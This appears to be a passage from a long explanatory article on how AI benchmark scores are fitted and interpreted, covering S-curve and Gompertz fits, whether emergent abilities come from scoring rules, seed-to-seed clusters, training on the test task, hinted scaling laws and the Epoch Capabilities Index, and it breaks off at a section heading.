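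Several supposed safeguards made no reliable difference. Tests with private questions looked much like public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either, and that comparison is more reliable because it sets 31 tests against 28 of similar age. Avoiding templated questions also made no reliable difference. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the gap. Tests written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than other tests of comparable age. The paper states this as a finding in its abstract but cautions in its analysis that age still confounds the comparison.

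### Logistic, Gompertz or a straight line

A snapshot of the top five doesn't show how the scores changed over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, with scores available for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. For five of the benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the best score to date. The Gompertz is an S-curve that leaves its floor quickly and approaches its ceiling slowly. The table gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC) for each fit, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better.

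| Test | Points fitted | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The AIC values for the logistic and the Gompertz never differ by more than 1.3, too little to choose between them. The fitted ceilings are also doubtful, since HumanEval's is 104%. Both S-curves have four parameters, a lot for seven to ten data points. The standard small-sample correction to AIC, which penalises parameters more heavily, would favour the straight line on all five tests. But a straight line can't be right for long, because it soon passes 100%, so the data are probably too sparse to reveal the shape.

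The choice of curve matters when converting scores to logits. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the simplest Gompertz curve is p = exp(−e^(−x)). If x rises from −1 to 3 in steps of 1, the scores are 7%, 37%, 69%, 87% and 95%, and the steps between them in logits are 2.11, 1.35, 1.12 and 1.04. Steady progress therefore appears to slow by about half on the logit scale, mostly at low scores. The transformation that straightens this curve is −ln(−ln p). However, Krakauer's curves plot scores against calendar time, so even a clearly better Gompertz fit could mean either that the test was asymmetric and progress was steady, or that the test was symmetric and progress really was slowing.

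Multi-step questions are one reason to expect lopsided tests. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes a model in which the chance of answering such a question correctly is a logistic curve raised to a power. If a question needs k equally hard steps, all of them correct, the logit of that chance grows k times as fast near the floor as near the ceiling. As k increases, and after a shift along the ability scale, the curve approaches the Gompertz. Questions with several alternative routes to the answer bend the logit line the other way, so steady progress seems to accelerate.

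In a stitched series, this can produce a false speed-up where one test replaces another. Models start near the floor of a new test, where their logits rise fastest if the test has many-step tasks. On a Gompertz-shaped test, a logit scale that gives the right growth rate at a score of 50% would overstate growth at a score of 10% by about 85%. Psychometricians have warned of related problems. *Flexible Bayesian modelling in dichotomous item response theory* (2019) cautions that ignoring asymmetry may compromise a scale that spans school grades, and *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) notes that the ability scale may absorb the mismatch.

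Krakauer also points out that the set of informative tests keeps changing as older tests saturate and newer ones replace them. Developers rarely run late models on early tests such as HellaSwag, and early models predate GPQA, so which scores are missing depends on when a model was released. Newer tests continued to replace older ones in 2026.

This affects one of Krakauer's main results. Across four of the tests, the average correlation fell from 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer takes the drop as a sign that models were specialising. But ceilings could cause a similar drop, because when scores bunch near the top, noise makes up more of the remaining differences. Four models are too few to separate the two explanations.

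## Sudden abilities in language models and the scoring rules that produce them

Researchers also plot benchmark scores against the amount of computation used to train each model. Some scores stay at the level of guessing while training compute grows a hundredfold or more, then rise much more abruptly than a gentle S-curve would. In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether such jumps come from the models or from the rules that turn answers into scores.

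*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with training compute in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared | Training compute |
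|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (comparing a word's meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

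On Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the reason. PaLM, which has the same general design, beat chance after its developers scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters. But Wei and colleagues don't treat such size thresholds as fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models at least twice its size did not.

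The horizontal axis of their plots is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples of compute, and this alone can make a curve look sudden. Suppose a score were proportional to compute and reached 80% at 10²⁴ operations. It would be 8% at 10²³, 0.8% at 10²² and 0.08% at 10²¹, which would look like a flat line with a sharp upturn at the end. A logarithmic axis is still a sensible choice because a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute. If developers multiply compute by the same factor every year, equal distances also stand for equal periods of time. But the plots have few points along this axis. The two GPT-3 models in the first two rows of the table are next to each other in size, yet the larger took 13 times as much compute, and the curve between them could have almost any shape.

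Wei and colleagues also noted that scoring by exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, could hide gradual improvement on long answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

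### Why exact matching delays a score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a simple model. A language model writes its answer in tokens, chunks of text such as a short word or a few digits. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

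| Chance that a token is right (p) | Chance of an exact match (p¹⁰) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The exact-match score rises by about 80 points while p rises by 19. A model with a p of 0.50 would match one answer in a thousand, so it would usually score zero on a 200-question test.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of the number of parameters N. With a positive exponent α and a constant c, the exact-match score is

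p^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^(−α))

When plotted against the logarithm of N, this is a Gompertz curve, the lopsided S of the previous section. A larger L moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. A model needs L^(1/α) times as many parameters to reach the same score on an L-token answer as on a single token. If α were 0.5, a ten-token answer would take a model 100 times the size. The jump looks sudden because longer answers shift the flat start and steep middle of the S into the range of sizes that researchers have tested. Small models already get single tokens right fairly often, so a plot of p shows only the flattening top. The shift also fits the order of Wei's examples, in which longer sums came later.

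Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive the same delay for answers with k fields that must all be right. When they gave such tasks to current language models, the exact score stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. This fits the formula, but one system is weak evidence about the shape of a curve.

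Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't independent. Questions also differ in difficulty, which makes the jump in exact-match scores less abrupt. If p is 1 on half of the questions and 0.8 on the other half, its average is 0.9, but the exact-match score for ten tokens is 55%, compared with 35% if p were 0.9 on every question.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns more probability to the right option than to any other. If the most likely wrong option has 25%, raising the right option from 24% to 26% turns a wrong answer into a right one. The benchmark's score jumps only if many answers change from wrong to right at about the same model size.

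### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They asked four GPT-3-family models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two 2-digit numbers and to add two 4-digit numbers. Under exact matching, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, the improvement became gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance, and scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

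The larger sample is better evidence than edit distance. A model can score better on edit distance without learning to add, by learning how long a sum should be and how it probably starts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) raise the related objection that a smooth alternative metric doesn't explain a sudden rise in exact matches, which are often what people care about. Larger samples avoid that problem because they keep the original metric. Still, four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

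The second test used published BIG-Bench results. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family. This is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the typical change in score from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). It is high when one large jump occurs among tiny changes. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had annotated by hand appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

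The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is reported without the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If most results use them, most jumps would appear under those metrics whatever the cause. A direct comparison on Google's LaMDA models is more convincing. Their jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Luck may also account for some jumps, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations to search (the paper gives the number as about a million).

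For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed images, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Requiring every character in a group to be right produced similar jumps in models that classify handwritten characters.

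These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported abilities look like mirages. Later studies, including *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), have found jumps under continuous measures too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all.

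### Which transform straightens the curve

Taking logarithms undoes the power in p^L:

ln(p^L) = L·ln p

The length becomes a constant factor, and an analyst who knows L can recover p as the L-th root of the score. The logit doesn't have this property. In the next table, each model's logit of p is 1 higher than the previous model's, and all the models give ten-token answers. The last four columns show each model's gain over the previous one when the analyst transforms the exact-match score.

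| Logit of p | p | Exact match | Gain in log | Gain in logit | Gain in probit | Gain in double log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 73% | 4% | 3.80 | 3.84 | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 1.86 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 95% | 62% | 0.78 | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

On the logit scale, steady progress appears to slow by almost three quarters, while the raw score makes the same progress look like a sudden gain in ability. Both impressions are false. Gains also shrink on the probit scale and in the log column, where they shrink because ln p flattens as p approaches 1. Taking logs removes the effect of answer length, but it doesn't give an evenly spaced scale of ability.

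The double log, −ln(−ln(score)), comes closest. For an exact-match score it equals −ln(−ln p) − ln L, so the length L shifts every value by the same amount, and the analyst doesn't need to know it. Apart from the first step, the gains stay within 10% of the true value.

The probit is the natural choice when a score reports how often a normally distributed quantity crosses a threshold. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes such a score as P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous latent score and τ the threshold. If Z has mean m and standard deviation s, then

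P(Z > τ) = Φ((m − τ)/s)

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The probit inverts Φ and returns (m − τ)/s, the mean's distance from the threshold in standard deviations. For multiple-choice questions, Z could be the model's preference for the right option over its closest rival, which varies from question to question.

As in the earlier example of bell-curve difficulties, a smaller spread makes the score rise more abruptly. If s is 0.25 and m climbs from one unit below the threshold to one unit above it, the score goes from 0.003% to 99.997%. The probit still recovers steady progress in principle, but a test of ordinary length would record these scores as 0% and 100%. The probit also bends if s changes as models grow.

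The scale used for scores can affect which test models seem to improve on faster. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares models' scores on SQuAD, an established reading test, with their scores on four new ones, using a metric that gives partial credit. On one new test, scores rose 1.36 points for each point gained on SQuAD, so models seemed to improve faster there. When scores were converted to probits, the slope was 0.95 and the line fitted better (R² of 0.94 instead of 0.89). The choice between probit and logit mattered much less in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a similar comparison of image classifiers, where R² was between 0.995 and 0.998 for both.

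Transforming benchmark scores cannot restore information that the scoring rule discarded. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined how scores change at each stage of multiple-choice grading. For most benchmarks and model families, the log-probability of the right answer correlated most strongly with training compute. The correlation was weaker when that probability was calculated relative to the other listed options, and weakest for accuracy.

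### When no answer is right

Apparent jumps often start at a score of zero, which has no finite logit, probit or logarithm, so the analyst has to put some number there. A common remedy adds half a success and half a failure. With k successes in n attempts, the smoothed logit is

ln((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5))

Suppose one model gets none of 200 questions right and the next gets 10. The size of the jump then depends on the correction:

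| Correction | Logit for 0 of 200 | Logit for 10 of 200 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 success and 1 failure | −5.30 | −2.85 | 2.45 |
| Add half of each | −5.99 | −2.90 | 3.10 |
| Raise scores below 0.1% to 0.1% | −6.91 | −2.94 | 3.96 |

The length of the test matters even more. If the same two models got 0 and 1 questions right on a 20-question test, their scores would again be 0% and 5%, but adding half a right answer and half a wrong answer to each model's count would give a jump of only 1.15 in log-odds.

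In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) used the smoothed logit to re-examine an apparent case of emergence. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots act on needs that users imply but don't state. The hardest part comes after a user has signalled that a task is finished. The smallest models almost never offered anything useful at that point, while the best model did so 37% of the time. Across 24 styles of user, the smoothed logits of 16 models lay on roughly parallel lines, as they would if the models differed only in overall ability.

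Zero scores weaken this check. Each style has only about eight such cases, and Llama-3.2-8B passed just 2 of the 191. It therefore passed none in at least 22 styles, and its smoothed logit for each of those styles depends only on the number of cases.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a logit corrected for guessing. On multiple-choice tests, this logit is undefined for any score at or below the guessing rate, not just for a score of zero. A model that guesses among four options will score 25% or less about half the time.

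Measuring small success rates directly is better than any of these corrections. Hu and colleagues had a model answer each question repeatedly, up to about 100,000 times, until one or two answers passed, then divided the passes by the attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. On the double-log scale, the rates formed nearly a straight line against the logarithm of N, though improvement accelerated on a few tasks. Hu and colleagues used smaller models to predict a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test to within 0.05%. One of the tasks they studied, naming films from strings of emoji, had been a standard example of emergence.

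The method can itself overestimate success rates. If sampling stops at the first success, the estimate for a true rate of 1 in 100,000 averages about 11 times that rate. Waiting for the second success reduces this to about twice the true rate. The method also doesn't yet work where blind guessing can succeed, so it can't be used on multiple-choice tests.

### A many-step test in a stitched series

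A test that requires many correct steps and gives no partial credit enters a stitched series late and then climbs steeply. The six models in the transform table can illustrate this if one appears each year, from year 0 to year 5. An older test gives credit for each step, so a model's score is p, while a newer one requires ten correct steps in a row, so the score is p¹⁰. Between years 1 and 3, scores rise from 73% to 95% on the older test and from 4% to 62% on the newer one. The models have only kept improving at the same steps, but because the old test flattens on a chart just as the new one starts to climb, a reader could easily conclude that they had acquired a new ability.

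Converting scores on both tests to logits doesn't solve the problem, and the direction of the error depends on how the analyst joins the tests. Suppose the models from years 1 and 2 have taken both. If the analyst assumes that the tests have the same slope, measured growth is 2.15 units between those two years, then 1.41, 1.15 and 1.05 in the following years, so progress seems to jump and then gradually slow. If the analyst instead uses the two shared models to estimate the new test's slope, the estimate is 2.15. Growth then looks normal up to year 2 but falls to 0.66, 0.53 and 0.49 units a year, so steady progress seems to halve just after the changeover.

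Ho and colleagues estimate each benchmark's slope from all of its scores, which would give a result between these. But the first scores on a hard test are mostly low, so the estimated slope of a many-step test will be too high at first, and later progress will look slower than it is. With the double log on the new test and the same two shared models, the values for the last three years are 1.06, 1.09 and 1.10.

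If test-makers published how many steps each model got right, analysts could put the new test on the old scale without guessing at L. Counting steps is harder for tasks such as writing a working program, where nobody can say how many there are and a model may catch its own mistakes. For these tasks, an analyst can fit the series once with logits and once with the double log, and treat any bend that appears in only one fit as a possible effect of the scoring rule.

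## Jumps that remain when the scoring rule is changed

Several experiments have found sudden jumps that remain under smoother scoring rules, so scoring rules don't cause every jump. In other experiments, the jump moves to a different model size when researchers change the training data but not the scoring rule.

### Two clusters of training runs

A number called the seed determines a language model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees its training data. Large runs are expensive, so researchers usually train one model per size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of very small models. In their main experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their seeds.

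At many sizes, the exact-match scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster. A plot of one seed's scores across sizes could therefore show a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

Exact match is the very rule under suspicion, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the maximum token loss. With all earlier tokens given correctly, they compute the loss −ln p on each right token, take the largest loss in each answer and average it over all the sums:

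error = average over sums of max(−ln p₁, −ln p₂, …, −ln p_L)

The measure is the maximum token loss, because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong. If a model assigns 99% probability to each of 39 correct digits but only 1% to the fortieth, its average loss is only 0.12, while its maximum loss is 4.6. The measure has no cutoff, so a small change in the token losses changes it only slightly, yet the models still formed two clusters.

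A jump that remains under a continuous measure is less likely to be a scoring artefact, but it could still be one, because continuous measures can also squeeze values together. Suppose the logits of models' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Then 23% of the models score below 10%, another 23% above 90%, and only 5% between 45% and 55%. Loss has no upper limit, so it doesn't squeeze bad models together, but it still crowds good ones near zero.

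A grammar experiment in the same paper is harder to explain as an effect of the scoring rule. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first one. They were then tested on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, with each group having learned one of the rules. Three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly.

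### How a mix of clusters looks on average

The average score of many runs is the share of successes times their typical score, plus the share of failures times theirs. In this invented example, failing runs score 2%, successful runs score 80%, and only the share of successes changes with model size:

| Model size | Share of successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
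| 2 | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 33% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 49% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 6 | 95% | 76% | 80% |

The average score rises smoothly with model size, while the most common score jumps from 2% to 80%. A developer who trains one model per size gets a curve with a single clean jump about 55% of the time, though the jump doesn't always occur at the same size. Nearly all the other curves jump up and fall back at least once.

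Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern on an addition task. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. But the cluster of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly, once models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer. So there was a real threshold, but it came well before the size at which a typical run improved. On a counting task, the average score across all runs fell over a range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept getting better.

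Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took two existing Qwen2.5 models, reset their last layers to random values and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the 80 restarts of the smaller model scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce valid answers. When the questions made up 10%, a second cluster of restarts scored 25% or higher. The larger model, with three times the parameters, had no cluster near 0% on the 10% mix.

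The clusters remained when a continuous loss replaced accuracy, and the loss also revealed clusters among the weak models that accuracy had lumped together. But the main clusters differ mostly in whether the models have learned the answer format. The models also knew this format before the reset, and relearning it may differ from learning it for the first time.

### Jumps during training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks for the cause of such jumps inside the model. It studies Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, all ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between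 two saved checkpoints, at a different time for each seed.

The researchers then copied the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses, from just after the jump into the version from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that a specific internal change caused the jump. The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks. The tasks are also simple, and it is unclear whether larger models acquire more complex skills this way.

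Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, provide weaker evidence from a much smaller model, which had 3.6 million parameters and was trained to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change such as boiling. Between training steps 230 and 250, several statistics of the model's output changed together, while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed.

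Hong and Hong argue that several independent measures changing at once rules out a scoring artefact, but their measures aren't independent. One of them counts the correct words in each window of 21 words and divides the variance of that count by its mean. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is

21q(1 − q) / 21q = 1 − q

The same ratio for incorrect words is q. As a model learns to spell, the ratio for correct words must therefore fall from near 1, and the ratio for incorrect words must rise towards 1. Hong and Hong present this "flip" as a sign of reorganisation. The formula doesn't explain why the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition, so something else may also be happening. But Hong and Hong also rely on exact matching, since they count a word as correct only if every letter is right. They acknowledge that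 they tested one architecture on one small dataset and haven't linked the statistics to changes inside the model.

### Why a smooth loss doesn't give a predictable score

Multiple-choice scores can also move abruptly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, not only on the probability of the right answer, which usually rises smoothly as the model improves. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identify this dependence on the wrong options as a major reason why such scores are hard to predict from training compute.

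If three successive models give the right option probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, and the strongest wrong option gets 15%, 35% and 30%, the first and third models answer correctly but the second doesn't, even though the loss on the right answer fell at every step. A model that gives the right option 40% succeeds if three wrong options have 20% each, but fails if a single wrong option has 60%.

Scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, became much less predictable when the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total for all listed options. Before this step, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of the questions. Afterwards, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel the fluctuations, because accuracy changes only when one option becomes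 more probable than another.

The Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, and using it barely made performance more predictable. This qualifies the earlier result on LaMDA, where switching to the Brier score removed the jumps, because a measure can smooth a curve without making it predictable.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) examines how the benefit of looking up documents changes as models grow and train on more text. The benefit shrank on five of six multiple-choice benchmarks when measured by the probability of the right answer, but grew on all six when measured by the share of correct choices.

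### Training for the test task

A model may know a fact but be unable to use it in some kinds of questions. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model took 70,000 training steps to become competent at recalling facts by completing sentences, 99,000 for multiple-choice questions, and 868,000 for multiple-choice questions with a negation.

Developers can bring such a skill forward by including similar questions in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, because the model practises the kind of task without seeing the test questions. They evaluated 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and described the scores with a flat line followed by a slope:

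score = r + α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute and cₑ is the point where scores start to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

Next, they trained the older models on increasing amounts of multiple-choice practice questions from other tests and measured their MMLU scores along the way. The last column of the table shows how well a straight line fits the scores when they are plotted against the logarithm of compute.

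| Practice examples | Compute at which MMLU scores leave the floor | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Practice lowered the starting point by a factor of 23 without any change to the scoring rule. Switching to the Brier score left the jump in place. The curve did become smoother when the researchers stopped listing the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. This fits the Qwen experiment, in which the format separated the main clusters. But the formula has a sharp corner built in, so cₑ can't show how abruptly scores leave the floor.

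Training practices can also bend a trend line over time. At equal compute, the newer models beat the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After all the models had received the same practice, both gaps shrank to about half a point. On a plot against release dates, the spread of such training would look like sudden progress in knowledge or mathematics. Converting the scores to logits wouldn't reveal the cause. Around a score of 40% on MMLU, a 7-point gain becomes about 0.5 logits after correction for guessing, whether it comes from such training or from learning more facts. The comparison holds compute constant, so it doesn't cast doubt on gains from larger training runs.

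### Whether jumps can be forecast

A real jump can still be predictable. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes predicting one look more feasible than before. It tests models with hints, such as a worked solution with some of its words hidden, so that small models get some answers right. On GSM8K without hints, Delphi models score near zero up to about 10²² operations of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scores above 7%.

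They then fit one curve to all the hint levels:

score = max(f, c + (d − c)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is now the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, c and d are the limits of the S-curve, and scores stay flat at f until the curve rises above it. Compute and help enter the same sum, so the formula treats more help as equivalent to more compute. Forecasting a larger model's ordinary score means setting H to zero.

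The best forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, it predicted to within 3 points the 25.9% score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. A standard curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

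For GSM8K, this suggests that the sudden rise continues a trend already present in small models. This doesn't contradict the finding of two clusters. The fit uses averages over three seeds at every size except the largest, and an average can be predictable even when single runs aren't. Delphi's models share one training recipe, unlike the models in a typical chart of AI progress.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularity in how task scores change with scale but don't eliminate it. It cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and evidence that training loss tracks ability as long as the training data stay the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits every task. Its neural network, which learns from earlier models' scores, predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error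 of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves.

### What a transform can show about a jump

Any series of rising scores becomes a straight line under some transform, so finding one after the fact is not evidence that progress was steady. The straight line is better evidence if the transform follows from the test's design, such as a double log for answers that take ten steps, and if the same transform also straightens the scores of other model families. Even then, it shows only that steady progress could have produced the jump.

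A transform that preserves order can shrink the gap between the two clusters, but it can't move a run from one to the other. Transforming the average hides the clusters. In the invented example above, the average at the fourth size is 49%, and its logit lies on a smooth curve, yet no run scores near 49%. With only one run per size, as in most published results, the analyst can't tell a steep S-curve from a lucky seed.

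A benchmark's total score follows a gentle S-curve even if models learn to answer each question abruptly, as long as the thresholds for different questions are spread out. The total jumps when many questions depend on the same new skill. The clearest example is using the answer format, which every question requires. To check whether the format caused a jump, an analyst can retest the models from both sides of the jump in another format, or give them all the same practice first. If the jump remains, the next step is to compare several random seeds or intermediate checkpoints, which developers of the largest models rarely release.

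## How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns many S-curves into one line

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. A sudden jump on one test changes a model's index value only slightly, but the trend line depends partly on how well the same form of S-curve fits every test.

### Fitting 253 numbers to 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run some of the benchmarks and collected the other scores from outside sources. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. The researchers left out any model with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to link the benchmarks. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, they used the highest.

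With the floor fixed at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, the general S-curve shrinks to

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's ability. That makes 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale and leaves 253 numbers to estimate. A least-squares routine looks for the values that minimise the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, plus a penalty of strength 0.1 on the squares of the parameters.

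Every benchmark score counts equally, however many questions the benchmark has. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make its questions count double, even though the models' answers would be the same.

The fit uses no release dates, so the trend over time has to be estimated separately. Ho and colleagues drew a line through the models that had the highest ability at release and found a rise of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

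These figures cover only 2023 onwards. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowers the rate to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). Progress may have been slower before 2023, or there may be too few early scores to link the old tests to the new ones reliably. The longer fit also makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.0 units) much larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (0.6), which doesn't match many users' memory of the two steps. Ho and colleagues suggest that the sparse early data may explain this. A single rate also hides a possible change of pace in 2024.

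The equation predicts scores reasonably well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several of them do worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Roughly the reverse is true of Gemini models. Some errors are large. In data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the index, Falcon-180B and Llama 3.1-8B have nearly the same index value (114 and 116) but score 54% and 82% on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

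### Where the shape of the curve matters

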